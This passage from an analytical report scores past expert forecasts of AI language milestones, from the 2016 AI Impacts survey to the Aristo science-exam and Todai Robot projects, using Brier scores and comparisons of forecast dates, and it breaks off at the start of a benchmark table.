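He judged that ten of the 32 milestones had been met, with a 90% range of seven to 15, and estimated that the respondents had expected about nine. He calculated their Brier score as 0.21. The squared gaps calculated from his table total 6.80, and 6.80 / 32 = 0.2125, so his arithmetic is right.

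He also tested how the score would have changed if respondents had expected everything later or sooner. He found that it would have been 0.27 if every date had been 1.5 times as far away and 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times closer, which suggests that the forecasts were not badly off in either direction overall. Shifting the dates may worsen the score by less than he reported, though. This report's calculation, which applies his stated rounding rule to the shifted dates, gives 0.24 for the later dates and 0.25 for the earlier ones, both still worse than the original score. His 0.27 can be matched only by giving milestones that haven't reached their 10% date a probability of 0% instead of 10%.

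A score of 0.21 beats the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%. It does not beat the base rate. Ten of 32 is 31.25%, and a forecaster who gave every milestone that probability would have scored

0.3125 × 0.6875 = 0.215.

The respondents' score of 0.2125 is practically the same as the score from assigning every question the correct overall rate. Someone who guessed that rate could therefore have matched a score described as fairly good without knowing whether AI was more likely to succeed at poker or theorem-proving.

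A constant guess of 20% would have scored 0.23, so hindsight accounts for only a small part of the tie.

Despite the tie, the milestones that respondents considered likelier did happen more often. By Levermore's rule, they gave eight milestones a chance of at least 50%, and four of those happened. They gave the other 24 a chance of 10%, and six happened. They lost their advantage by being too confident in both directions. For the less likely group, 10% was too low, since a quarter of those milestones happened. In the likelier group, Angry Birds, folding laundry and two other milestones did not happen.

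The result also depends on a few disputed rulings. Levermore first published a score of 0.19, then reversed two rulings after readers objected. He decided that machines had not mastered the game StarCraft but could explain their play in games, so the number of milestones met stayed at ten. The StarCraft reversal did not change the score, because that forecast was 50% and its squared gap is 0.25 either way. The forecast for explaining play was 10%, so its squared gap rose from 0.01 to 0.81, which raised the overall score to 0.21.

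Two debatable rulings, on translation and essays, are enough to change the verdict on the forecasts from "fairly good" to no better than a coin flip. Levermore ruled that machine translation had not met its milestone, partly because three bilingual friends thought they were still better than machines at translating web pages. Other people who tried ChatGPT at the time disagreed. If both translation and essays count as met, the score for all 32 milestones rises to 0.26 by his rule, slightly worse than always saying 50%.

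### The language milestones on their own

The next table applies Levermore's rule and his 2023 rulings to the nine language milestones. It also repeats the calculation with interpolated probabilities, because rounding throws away much of what respondents said. Interpolation draws a straight line between the two nearest answers. For essays, the probability at 5.5 years is

0.10 + 0.40 × (5.5 − 2) / (7 − 2) = 0.38,

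well above the 10% that rounding gives. For milestones that had not reached their 10% date, the line starts from zero in 2016. All the scores in this table are this report's calculations.

| Milestone | Levermore's ruling | Rounded chance | Squared gap | Interpolated chance | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid questions | Met | 50% | 0.25 | 54% | 0.21 |
| Open-ended factual questions | Met | 10% | 0.81 | 14% | 0.74 |
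| Questions without definite answers | Met | 10% | 0.81 | 20% | 0.64 |
| Amateur-level translation | Unmet | 10% | 0.01 | 35% | 0.12 |
| Telephone banking | Unmet | 10% | 0.01 | 43% | 0.19 |
| History essay | Unmet | 10% | 0.01 | 38% | 0.14 |
| Bestselling fiction | Unmet | 10% | 0.01 | 5.5% | 0.003 |
| Newly discovered language | Unmet | 10% | 0.01 | 5.5% | 0.003 |
| New language from subtitles | Unmet | 10% | 0.01 | 14% | 0.02 |
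| **Average** | | | **0.21** | | **0.23** |

The three question-answering milestones score 0.62 with rounding and 0.53 with interpolation. Both scores are very poor, more than twice the score of always saying 50%. If Levermore's rulings are right, respondents were far too cautious about machines answering questions. These three milestones make up less than a tenth of the survey but account for more than a quarter of its total squared error.

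Levermore's rulings may be too generous to the systems of early 2023. If the open-ended and factoid milestones are both judged unmet because nobody had shown that a machine could beat an expert, the three forecasts score 0.36 with rounding and 0.32 with interpolation. That is still worse than 0.25, but by a much smaller margin. The base rate is not a useful comparison here, because all three events happened by Levermore's rulings, so a forecaster who knew the base rate would have scored a perfect zero.

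Across all nine milestones, the rounded score is 0.21, slightly better than the base-rate score of 0.22 for three successes in nine. That average combines poor forecasts on question answering with nearly perfect ones on everything else. The nearly perfect results depend on counting essays and translation as unmet. If both count as met, the rounded score for all nine milestones rises to 0.39, far worse than the new base-rate score of 0.25.

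The rounding rule causes much of this jump. Respondents gave the essay and translation milestones each more than a one-in-three chance of being met by early 2022, but the rule treats both chances as 10%. With interpolated probabilities, counting both milestones as met raises the score only from 0.23 to 0.29. That is still somewhat worse than the base rate, but it means the researchers were only moderately too cautious.

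Levermore's rounding made almost no difference over the whole survey, although he thought it made the respondents look worse than they were, since interpolation gives a score of 0.22 across all 32 milestones. Interpolation improves the scores on milestones that happened and worsens them on those that didn't, and the two effects nearly cancel. They don't cancel within the language group once essays and translation are counted as met, so any score for that group should be reported with the method used.

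### The ten-year forecasts

Levermore left out the fixed-years version because its first deadline, ten years after the survey, had not arrived. That deadline passed in mid-2026. The fixed-years answers are simpler to score because respondents gave a probability for that exact date, which removes the need to round or interpolate. Evidence from later in 2026 can still help, since a system that existed in the autumn was very probably feasible by June.

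The fixed-probabilities answers also give a probability at ten years, so the two halves of the survey can be compared on the same events. For translation and essays, ten years falls between two answers, so the probability is interpolated. The first two columns of numbers come from AI Impacts' published medians.

| Milestone | Fixed-years chance | Fixed-probabilities chance | Lenient ruling | Strict ruling |
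|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid questions | 50% | 90% | Met | Not shown |
| Open-ended factual questions | 50% | 50% | Met | Not shown |
| Questions without definite answers | 40% | 50% | Met | Met |
| Amateur-level translation | 50% | 65% | Met | Unmet |
| Telephone banking | 40% | 90% | Disputed | Not shown |
| History essay | 25% | 65% | Met | Not shown |
| Bestselling fiction | 1% | 10% | Unmet | Unmet |
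| Newly discovered language | 20% | 10% | Unmet | Unmet |
| New language from subtitles | 30% | 50% | Unmet | Unmet |

For telephone banking, people who had to name dates were 90% confident within ten years, while people who had to give a probability for ten years said 40%. Chance may explain part of the gap, because only 31 people in total answered about this milestone. But the two groups' essay forecasts differ by a similar amount, 65% and 25%.

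Counting "not shown" as unmet, this report's calculation gives the following Brier scores.

| Rulings | Milestones met | Fixed-years score | Fixed-probabilities score | Base-rate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, telephone banking unmet | 5 of 9 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Lenient, telephone banking met | 6 of 9 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Strict | 1 of 9 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

On the lenient reading, the fixed-years respondents did about as well as someone who always said 50%. Three of their nine answers were exactly 50%. Each of those adds 0.25 to their score whatever the outcome, so the arguments about web questions and translation don't affect it. Their worst miss was the essay. They gave it a 25% chance and it happened, which adds a squared gap of 0.56, more than a quarter of their total.

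They underestimated progress. Their probabilities add up to about three of the nine milestones within ten years, and five or six happened on the lenient reading. The fixed-probabilities respondents expected nearly five. If telephone banking was feasible by mid-2026, their score of 0.12 is good by any of the usual comparisons and about half the base-rate score.

The strict reading reverses the order of the two groups. If only one of the nine milestones was met, the fixed-years respondents overestimated the total by two and the others by almost four. Both groups then do worse than the base rate, although the base rate is unusually hard to beat with only one success in nine.

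For most of these milestones, the lenient reading is closer to what the organisers asked. They set the bar for translation at the level of an unskilled bilingual person, required good answers but not perfect ones, and told respondents to think about what a lab could build. But for the two web-question milestones, the words "better than an expert" support the strict reading. Applying the strict reading to only those two raises the fixed-probabilities score from 0.12 to 0.20 if telephone banking was feasible, and leaves the fixed-years score at 0.24.

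The scores also depend on the "unmet" rulings on new languages. If a leading lab could have built both of those translation systems by mid-2026, and telephone banking was feasible too, the fixed-years score would rise to 0.35 and the fixed-probabilities score to 0.20. A cautious forecast can look better than it was because labs had no interest in the task.

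## Whether the 2016 survey showed skill or luck

Under the lenient rulings, the researchers who named dates in 2016 forecast ten years of language progress well. Their scores can't show whether they understood where the field was going or gave vague answers that happened to fit. AI Impacts asked new groups of researchers almost the same questions in 2022 and 2023, and the changes in the forecast dates give some evidence.

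### Two ways to look right

Two groups of forecasters could both have predicted in 2016 that machines would write a good history essay in 2023, one because it had reasons to expect that year and the other because it said "seven years" about any task that sounded fairly hard. Both would have looked prescient in 2023. If asked again in 2022, however, the first group would still have said 2023, while the second would have said 2029.

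A simple ratio measures the difference:

slip = (new date − old date) / (years between the surveys).

A group's slip is 0 if it keeps predicting the same year and 1 if it keeps predicting the same number of years ahead.

The 2016 answers can also be tested for skill without a second survey. If respondents knew which tasks were easier, their dates should fit the outcomes better than the same dates assigned to the tasks at random. Levermore tried one random reassignment, which worsened the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.31. With his rulings and rounding rule, the average over all possible reassignments is better than that, at 0.27, and about one in nine scores at least as well as the respondents did. This is weak evidence of skill.

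### Alexander's comparison of 2016 and 2022

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 answers for all 32 milestones and was impressed by the 2016 respondents. He counted six milestones that came earlier than their median date and six that came later or were overdue. His table shows eight that were late or overdue, one of them by only half a year, but the errors still go in both directions.

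The 2022 answers looked much worse. By June 2023, Alexander counted nine milestones as achieved, all of them before the 2022 respondents' median date. Eight had come before the date to which respondents gave even a 10% chance. (He describes these as outside the 90% confidence interval, but a range from a 10% date to a 90% date covers only 80%.)

Three of the nine achievements had happened before the 2022 survey began. The program Pluribus beat leading poker professionals in 2019, yet the 2022 respondents expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. They expected machines to group unfamiliar images and write simple Python code in 2025, but Alexander dates both achievements to 2021.

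ChatGPT, which OpenAI released less than four months after the survey closed, could do five more of the tasks. Respondents had forecast that these were four to ten years away. The forecasts match those in Alexander's table for sorting long lists, explaining moves in a game and the three kinds of question answering. Under the survey's definition of "feasible", the correct answer was, strictly, zero years.

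The count of nine early milestones and none late is weak evidence, because no 2022 median fell before 2024 and so no milestone could yet be late in June 2023. The eight milestones that arrived before their 10% dates are better evidence. Even excluding the three that were already done, at least five of the other 29 arrived that early within the first year. If the forecasts were well calibrated, only about three would ever do so. But a single system accounts for five of the nine early milestones, so the respondents may have made one large mistake instead of several separate ones.

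The comparison is fair only if both sets of dates were calculated the same way, and they seem to have been. Alexander's 2016 dates match the fixed-probabilities medians that AI Impacts published, except for StarCraft, which he puts a year too early. In what appears to be his comment on Levermore's post, Alexander mentions using the raw 2022 dataset but doesn't name the version of the question. Only the fixed-probabilities version gives dates without curve-fitting, and 16 of the 32 dates are exactly five years after the survey, which is typical of a median of numbers that respondents typed in.

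From 2016 to 2022, the median forecast for the history essay moved two years later, from 2023 to 2025. The published 2016 date was 2026, but it comes from averaged curves, so comparing it with the 2022 median would make the forecast seem to have moved a year earlier.

Across the 32 milestones, Alexander found that the median date moved three years later in the six years between surveys, a slip of 0.5. That puts the respondents halfway between the two imaginary groups. This result is hard to interpret because respondents favored round numbers. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years. For eight of those 15 milestones, the 2022 median was exactly five years, so the date moved by only one year. This could mean that researchers still had roughly the same date in mind, or just that "five years" had replaced "ten years" as the usual answer for a moderately hard task.

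### How far the dates should have moved

Even a perfectly consistent forecaster has to push a date back if the event hasn't happened yet, because the early years of the forecast range have passed. A slip above 0 is not a mistake in itself. For example, someone who thinks a breakthrough is equally likely in every year until it happens should always forecast it the same number of years away.

The 2016 answers show how much slip to expect. Let F(t) be the probability they gave to a milestone arriving within t years. If it hasn't arrived after six years, the new median is the time m at which

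F(m) = [1 + F(6)] / 2.

For translation, the median respondent in 2016 gave a 10% chance within three years, 50% within seven and 90% within 15. Straight lines between these points give F(6) = 0.40, a 40% chance by 2022. Given that the milestone had not been reached by then, the new median is where the original curve reaches 0.70, which is 11 years after the survey, in 2027. The 2022 respondents also said 2027, so their date was later than the original median of 2023 by exactly the four years that the 2016 answers implied.

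The next table shows the same calculation for all nine language milestones, to about the nearest half-year. The first and last columns of dates come from Alexander.

| Milestone | 2016 date | 2016 date revised for non-arrival by 2022 | 2022 date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid questions | 2021 | 2024.5 | 2026.5 |
| Open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Questions without definite answers | 2026 | 2028 | 2032 |
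| Amateur-level translation | 2023 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Telephone banking | 2022 | 2024.5 | 2027 |
| History essay | 2023 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Bestselling fiction | 2046 | 2047.5 | 2032 |
| Newly discovered language | 2036 | 2038 | 2032 |
| New language from subtitles | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |

The median slip among these nine is two years, and about two years is justified just because the predicted events hadn't happened yet. The slipping dates are therefore poor evidence that the researchers were guessing. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues used the averaged curves to compare 18 of the 2016 tasks with their later versions. They found that 15 forecasts had moved later and three earlier. This is also poor evidence of guessing, because most forecasts for things that haven't happened yet should move later.

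A more serious problem is that the revised dates don't account for other news from those six years, including the transformer, pretraining and GPT-3. Anyone following that work had reason to expect language milestones sooner than the revised dates. The 2022 respondents gave earlier dates for essays, fiction and newly discovered languages. But for question answering, which ChatGPT would soon do well, none of their three dates was earlier than the revised one, and two were later.

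Each 2016 median rests on few answers, so a gap of a year or two in any single row could easily be chance.

### Platt's law and one language milestone

Alexander explains the pattern with Platt's law, named after Charles Platt, who observed that forecasters always seem to put transformative AI about 30 years away. Thirty years is near enough to be interesting but far enough that nobody will ask which line of research leads there, and the forecaster will probably have retired by then. Alexander suggests that shorter forecasts work the same way, and that "six years" may be how a researcher says a problem is hard but solvable. If the problem is then solved in 2023, people who said "six years" in 2016 look very accurate and people who said it in 2022 look foolish, though both groups meant the same thing.

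Answering questions without definite answers is the milestone that fits this best. In 2016 the median respondent put it ten years away, in 2026. In 2022 the median was still ten years away, in 2032. The predicted date had moved back six years in six years, a slip of exactly 1. ChatGPT was released after the 2022 survey.

In October 2023 AI Impacts ran the survey again, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. According to Grace and colleagues, the researchers who named dates for this milestone expected a wait about five years shorter than in 2022, with an uncertainty range of roughly one to nine years. Subtracting five years from the 2022 figure of ten gives a wait of about five years, or 2028. This is approximate because the five-year figure compares averages with the extreme answers removed, not medians. But by October 2023 people had already been putting such questions to ChatGPT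 for almost a year.

For the history essay, by contrast, the median forecast fell from seven years away in 2016 to three in 2022, then by a little over a year more in 2023. Respondents kept close to a fixed date of about 2025, which was about two years too late if GPT-4 was the first system to meet the milestone.

In late 2019 another team ran a survey that might have filled the gap between 2016 and 2022. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, matched 49 people with their own answers from 2016, which avoids comparing different researchers. Several milestones seemed closer to respondents than they had in 2016. However, AI Impacts warns in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that the team had reworded many questions, so much of the data isn't directly comparable. The matched group is also small. If each person had forecast the same four milestones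 both times, there would be only about six repeated forecasts per milestone.

AI Impacts also ran a 2024 survey. In July 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the series, wrote that the results should be out soon, in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). The paper she and her colleagues published that October covers only 2022 and 2023, so the comparison here ends with 2023.

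### How much the wording changes the date

The surveys have two questions about the automation of all human work. Some respondents estimate when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when full automation of labour will be feasible, meaning that machines can do the same for every occupation. Because occupations consist of tasks, full automation should come no later than HLMI, but respondents put full automation much later in all three surveys. The table shows the dates Grace and colleagues report for when the averaged curves reach 50%.

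| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Years away | 45 | 38 | 24 |
| Full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Years away | 122 | 142 | 93 |
| Gap between the two dates | 77 | 104 | 69 |

The HLMI date passes the fixed-date test almost perfectly, since it moved by only one year from 2016 to 2022 and doesn't follow Platt's law at all. But researchers who knew when machines would be able to do everything would not have named a date 77 years later because the question said "occupation" instead of "task". The full automation date also moved 26 years later over the same period. A date can stay steady because researchers habitually answer the question the same way, so the steady HLMI date is weaker evidence of skill than it first seems.

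Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked the raw 2023 answers and found that the statistics had not created the gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years and full automation a 50% chance within 70. When the question instead fixed the period at 20 years, the median chances were 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation. He also replaced the gamma distribution with curves that pass exactly through each person's three answers, and the combined forecast hardly changed.

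The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents gave dates for four occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named a job they expected to be among the last to go. In 2023 they most often named computing and mathematical jobs. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate, which may well be their own, will probably name a later date. The HLMI question also included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, which the full automation question did not. Grace and colleagues don't know which difference matters most, but they count such large effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

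Articles usually quote only one of the two dates, which can mislead readers. Adamczewski checked 20 recent articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave at least one of the dates, and six of those gave only the HLMI date.

### Explanations for the 2022 answers

The 2022 respondents might be excused if they read the tasks strictly, didn't know the latest results, or doubted that a survey would ask about something already done.

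The strict reading is somewhat persuasive for the two kinds of web question, since ChatGPT clearly didn't outdo experts on them in 2022. But the 2016 respondents read the same wording, so a reading that defends the second group's forecasts also makes the first group's date of 2021 for factoid questions badly wrong. People who had watched GPT-3 make things up may have started to read the wording more strictly, though nobody has tested this. The strict reading doesn't explain the forecast for questions without definite answers, because respondents put that milestone ten years away even though it required only good answers.

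The third reply is that a researcher asked in 2022 when a machine will play winning poker may assume the question means something harder than what Pluribus did. AI Impacts deliberately kept every 2016 task in the later surveys, including those it might judge already achieved. Alexander uses the ChatGPT milestones as a control, because no public system had clearly met them when the survey closed and respondents had no reason to suspect a trick. Respondents placed these milestones about as many years away as other hard tasks. He also notes that a few people answered zero for tasks already achieved, so the survey allowed that answer.

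The evidence best supports the second reply. Few of the respondents who happened to get the poker question would have worked on poker. In the discussion under his post, Levermore also concluded that respondents seemed poorly informed about recent developments across the field. The 2023 results also support this reply. After a year in which ChatGPT received wide attention, the forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks, and the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier.

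But not knowing the latest results itself limits forecasting skill. If researchers in 2022 didn't know that AI had already done a task, it's hard to believe that researchers in 2016 had good reasons for choosing 2023 over 2020 or 2028. The 2016 respondents' correct forecasts also included ChatGPT, as Alexander appears to have pointed out in a comment, so it's wrong to say that progress was predictable until 2022 and then stopped being so.

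The 2016 respondents probably had some skill. They expected AI to take years rather than decades to do most language tasks, and much longer to write bestselling fiction, and so far they have been right. The accuracy of particular dates, such as 2023 for the history essay, looks mostly like luck.

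## Scoring predictions about reading comprehension and question answering

Unlike the survey respondents, named researchers rarely gave dates for progress in reading and question answering. None of the remarks below includes a probability, so they can't be given Brier scores, but the error is easy to calculate for the few that include a year.

### Two video tests from 2014

Geoffrey Hinton's remark about a program telling the story of a YouTube video does have a deadline. He allowed five years in a Reddit question-and-answer session that KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014) dates to November 2014, so the deadline was November 2019. His wording, "I will be disappointed if" (KDnuggets, *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything*, 2014), falls between a hope and a forecast, but most people would take it to mean that he thought success more likely than not.

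Gary Marcus had proposed a harder version that June in the New Yorker post *What Comes After the Turing Test?* (2014). A chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy had just fooled a third of the judges in a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. Marcus thought this mainly tested how gullible people are. He wanted a program that could watch "any arbitrary TV program or YouTube video" and answer questions about it. One of his sample questions was why Walter White, the main character of *Breaking Bad*, considered having an associate killed. Marcus repeated the proposal in Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*.

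Answering other people's questions is a stricter test than telling a story, because a program that tells a story can leave out whatever it failed to follow. Marcus's sample question requires the program to keep track of a character's motives.

Hinton's prediction was about telling a story, which needs several events and some connection between them, and no public system could do that for ordinary YouTube videos by November 2019. The easiest way to call him right would be to count captions, since by 2015 neural networks could write one sentence about a clip lasting a few seconds. But he presumably meant more than something researchers were about to achieve, because in the same answer he had named "really understanding videos and text" as the most exciting area of the next five years. In March 2017, nearly halfway to the deadline, the journalist John Pavlus still placed explaining a video's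 narrative "in the realm of sci-fi" in a sidebar for Scientific American.

That changed between late 2023 and early 2024, when general-purpose language models began to accept images and much longer inputs. Programmers had GPT-4 narrate a video from a selection of its frames. In February 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a 44-minute silent Buster Keaton film, and the model described the plot and picked out small details. Hinton had predicted that this would take five years, but it took about nine.

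The same models made the first serious attempt at Marcus's test. On Video-MME, a 2024 collection of 2,700 multiple-choice questions about 900 videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 75% correctly without subtitles. Its accuracy fell from about 82% on videos under two minutes to 67% on those longer than half an hour. Part of the difficulty is that a system that looks at one frame per second can miss a quick movement between frames, and later models that sample frames this way have the same problem. Machines met the lenient reading of Marcus's test in 2024, but success on the strict reading, which requires handling "any arbitrary" video, is "not shown".

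Marcus never said when he expected a machine to pass, and Marcus (2017) wrote that nobody knew. In NPR's *Moving Beyond The Turing Test To Judge Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he made a broader forecast about intelligent machines that people can really interact with, like the voice assistant in the film *Her*. He didn't expect them in the next 20 years and thought they might take 40 or 50.

If fluent spoken conversation is enough, GPT-4o met the description when OpenAI demonstrated it in May 2024, ten years after the forecast, and Marcus's estimate was at least ten years too late. If the machine must also keep up a relationship and pursue its own interests, as the one in the film does, the forecast may stay open until 2034. Scoring it now is a little unfair in either case, because it can't be proved right before then.

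### The Allen Institute's science exams

Oren Etzioni's Allen Institute chose a goal that was easier to measure. Its Aristo project, managed by Peter Clark, aimed to pass New York State's school science exams, starting with the fourth grade (ages nine and ten). *Innovators of Intelligence Look to Past* (Markoff, 2014) reports that in September 2014 Aristo scored 60% on the part of the fourth-grade exam without pictures. By December the score was 66%. Etzioni was still cautious about anything broader. In Xconomy's *Paul Allen’s Artificial Intelligence Push, Research Grants*, he said that reading a textbook and having commonsense knowledge were "very much green field for future research".

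Ernest Davis doubted that school exams were the right measure. In MIT Technology Review's *AI Software Goes Up Against Fourth Graders on Science Tests* (2015), he argued that examiners write questions that are hard for children and leave out things that are obvious to every child but hard for machines. His example was a multiple-choice question about when a cow that died yesterday will be alive again. Etzioni replied that pupils need such knowledge to interpret ordinary exam questions, so the exams test it indirectly.

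The institute then ran a public contest from October 2015 to February 2016, with a first prize of $50,000. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) describes it. Entrants built programs to answer eighth-grade science questions (ages 13 and 14), each with four options. Only 2,583 of the 21,298 questions in the final test were real. The organisers generated the rest to stop entrants from cheating by answering the questions by hand.

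Of 780 teams, 170 submitted a final program, and the best scored 59.31%. Guessing would score 25%, and a plain search of Wikipedia scored 40.7%. The winner, Chaim Linhart, estimated that searching well-chosen sources could alone reach 55%. His program gained the last few points partly from clues unrelated to science, such as the length of an answer or the presence of an option like "none of the above".

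All three prizewinners said that deeper reasoning with scientific knowledge would be the key to scoring 80% or higher, but they gave no date for reaching such scores.

In *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, an autumn 2016 interview in Scientific American, Oren Etzioni said that no program could read a chapter of a book and answer questions about it, as a ten-year-old can. He also put human-level AI, including a "true understanding of natural language", at least 25 years away. He based this on his own poll of fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which nobody expected it within ten years and a quarter said "never". His definition of human-level AI also includes crossing the street and making an omelet, so progress with text alone can't settle the forecast, which stays open until 2041.

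His 2017 comment that no program could get above 60% on an eighth-grade test was less careful. According to MIT Technology Review, Aristo had scored 63% on eighth-grade questions without diagrams in September 2015, before the contest began. The two question sets differed, which is a good reason not to treat either figure as a ceiling.

Clark made the project's one clear forecast. He told Seattle Weekly's *Is A.I. Smarter Than a Fifth Grader?*, in an article that seems to date from 2016, that Aristo could reach the fourth-grade pass mark of 65 sometime in 2017. Its average then was 49. The rest of the evidence shows how far away 65 was. About 45% of fourth-grade questions are multiple choice without a diagram, 25% are multiple choice with one, and the other 30% need a written answer, which Aristo didn't attempt. In 2015 it got 75% of the first kind right and 45% of the second. If every question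 carries equal marks, that gives

0.45 × 75 + 0.25 × 45 = 45,

close to the average that Clark reported. In 2019 Aristo averaged 92.8% on recent fourth-grade questions without diagrams. Unless it had also improved on diagrams, its total would still have been only 53. Clark told GeekWire in September 2019 that it still handled diagrams poorly except in a few special cases. His forecast was therefore very probably too early, by at least two years.

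Aristo's results on text alone improved much faster than almost anyone had expected. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reports scores of 91.6% on eighth-grade questions and over 83% on twelfth-grade ones. The eighth-grade test set had 119 questions, so the 91.6% score (109 correct answers) has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Aristo averaged 93.3% on exams from 2017 to 2019, which were written after the project began.

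Most of the improvement came from pretrained language models. For each of the four options, Aristo searched a body of text for relevant sentences and gave them to BERT or its successor RoBERTa, with the question and the option. The network scored each option, and Aristo chose the one with the highest score. The team had first trained the networks on general reading questions and then on science questions. Aristo also kept several older programs, including some built explicitly for reasoning, but they added little.

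This counts against the prizewinners' claim, though not decisively, because a network may do some of the reasoning internally. Clark and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that Aristo behaved systematically enough to suggest "some form of reasoning". They didn't claim that it answered questions the way a person would.

Clark and colleagues also tested for shortcuts. On some datasets, a program can do well without seeing the question because the wrong answers contain telltale words. A model trained on the answer options alone scored 38%, well above the 25% expected from guessing but far below the full system. They then added four wrong options to each question, chosen to fool Aristo, and its scores fell by about 10% even after retraining. Shortcuts therefore explain part of the result, but far from all of it.

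More importantly, Aristo's 91.6% score covers only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the questions on the eighth-grade exam. Aristo also struggled with hypothetical questions, such as what would happen to a plant if someone pulled off its leaves.

Etzioni told GeekWire that even a year earlier, "no one would have anticipated such rapid progress". This is a recollection, not a forecast, so it can't be scored. It is still unusually informative because he ran the institute that was working hardest on the problem and was describing expectations in September 2018, a month before Google published BERT. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that a later model, GPT-4, scored 96% on the harder part of the institute's own collection of science questions.

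### Japan's Todai Robot project

Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) started the Todai Robot project in 2011 to build a program that could get into the University of Tokyo, known as Todai. Applicants first sat a national multiple-choice exam, the Center Test, and then the university's own exam, which required written answers. NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013) gives the project's targets as a high score on the Center Test by 2016 and a pass in the university's exam in 2021.

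A target is not quite a forecast, since a team may aim for something it thinks it will probably miss. But Noriko Arai, the project's director, was still working toward the 2021 date when she spoke to Highlighting Japan in February 2016 for *Driving the Robotics Age* (2016). The program's best subject was world history, in which it had scored 76 on a mock test, 30 points above the average. The team had given it several thousand pieces of everyday knowledge, such as that people can't cause events after they die.

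Nine months later the team gave up the goal. According to *AI project shifting focus after robot flunks university exam again* (2016), the program had scored 57.1 on that year's mock test, no better than the year before. The scale has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If scores follow a bell curve, a score of 57.1 is higher than those of about 76% of candidates, but it was not enough for Todai. Arai told The Japan Times (2016) that AI was bad at questions requiring "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". The team turned to studying the skills needed for written answers.

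She was right that the program would miss its deadline, which The Japan Times gives as March 2022, but her explanation was less accurate. In November 2019, NTT's *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam* (2019) reported that the same project had scored 185 out of 200 on that year's Center Test. This is 64.1 on the standardised scale, better than about 92% of candidates. As with Aristo, the improvement came from pretrained networks, including BERT and a similar model called XLNet.

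A follow-up experiment gave mixed evidence about what XLNet had learned. One type of question in the English exam asks the candidate to find the sentence that doesn't belong in a passage of about eight sentences. The system had answered all 15 such questions from 2017 to 2019 correctly. In *XLNetを用いたセンター試験英語不要文除去問題の解答とその分析*, Sakamoto and Matsuzaki deleted the words that people considered most important for finding the answer, and accuracy didn't fall. This suggests that the network relied on something other than what a human reader would use. But when they masked just a few of the words that mattered most to the network, its confidence in the right answer sometimes fell sharply, and those words did fit the topic of the passage.

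Passing the full exam took several more years. The Tokyo company LifePrompt has tested OpenAI's models on it annually since 2024. Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams* reports that the 2024 model failed, the o1 model passed for the first time in 2025, and the 2026 model beat every human applicant. The 2026 model scored 503 out of 550 on the science papers, against the best applicant's 453, and 452 on the humanities papers, against the best applicant's 434. Teachers from a large cram school marked the written answers. The model was given the questions as images, including the diagrams, which Aristo had skipped.

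Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) gives the same scores but quotes a company official who said the previous year's model had not come close to passing. The first pass therefore came in 2025 or 2026, three or four years after the original target.

IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams* reports that ChatGPT scored 66% in 2024, 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026 on the national multiple-choice exam that replaced the Center Test, in the subjects a typical humanities applicant to Todai takes. Its weakest subject in 2026 was Japanese, at 90%, according to Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*.

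On the university's own exam, the 2026 model was weakest on essay questions in subjects like world history, scoring only 25%. World history had been the 2016 program's best subject on a mock test. These essays are harder than the high-school essay in the 2016 survey, but the low score is a reason for some caution about the lenient ruling on that milestone.

The project's researchers were also wrong about which exams would be harder for a computer. Yusuke Miyao, one of the project's leaders, told NII Today that elementary school exams would be harder than Todai's because they rely more on common sense. He gave the example of a factory that builds three cars a day and has to build 12. His colleague Tetsunari Inamura described beans stuck with butter to a metal rod, with a candle heating one end. He said a program that had passed the Todai exam still wouldn't be able to work out the order in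 which the beans fall off. GPT-4 solved 92% of a standard set of grade-school word problems in March 2023, a year before the OpenAI model that LifePrompt tested failed the Todai exam.

The researchers' reasoning made sense for the systems they were building. If a program translates each sentence into a formula, someone has to supply background facts, such as what a factory is. A language model learns such facts from ordinary text, which often implies them. In 2024, the harder mathematics held ChatGPT back, rather than a lack of background facts.

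### New benchmarks as implied forecasts

Researchers who publish a new benchmark implicitly predict that the gap between machines and people will last long enough for the test to be worth using. They rarely say how long they expect the gap to last, but the time until a system matched the human score can be measured.

| Benchmark | Released | Human score | First system above it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
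| SQuAD (exact match) | June 2016 | 82.3 | January 2018 | 19 |
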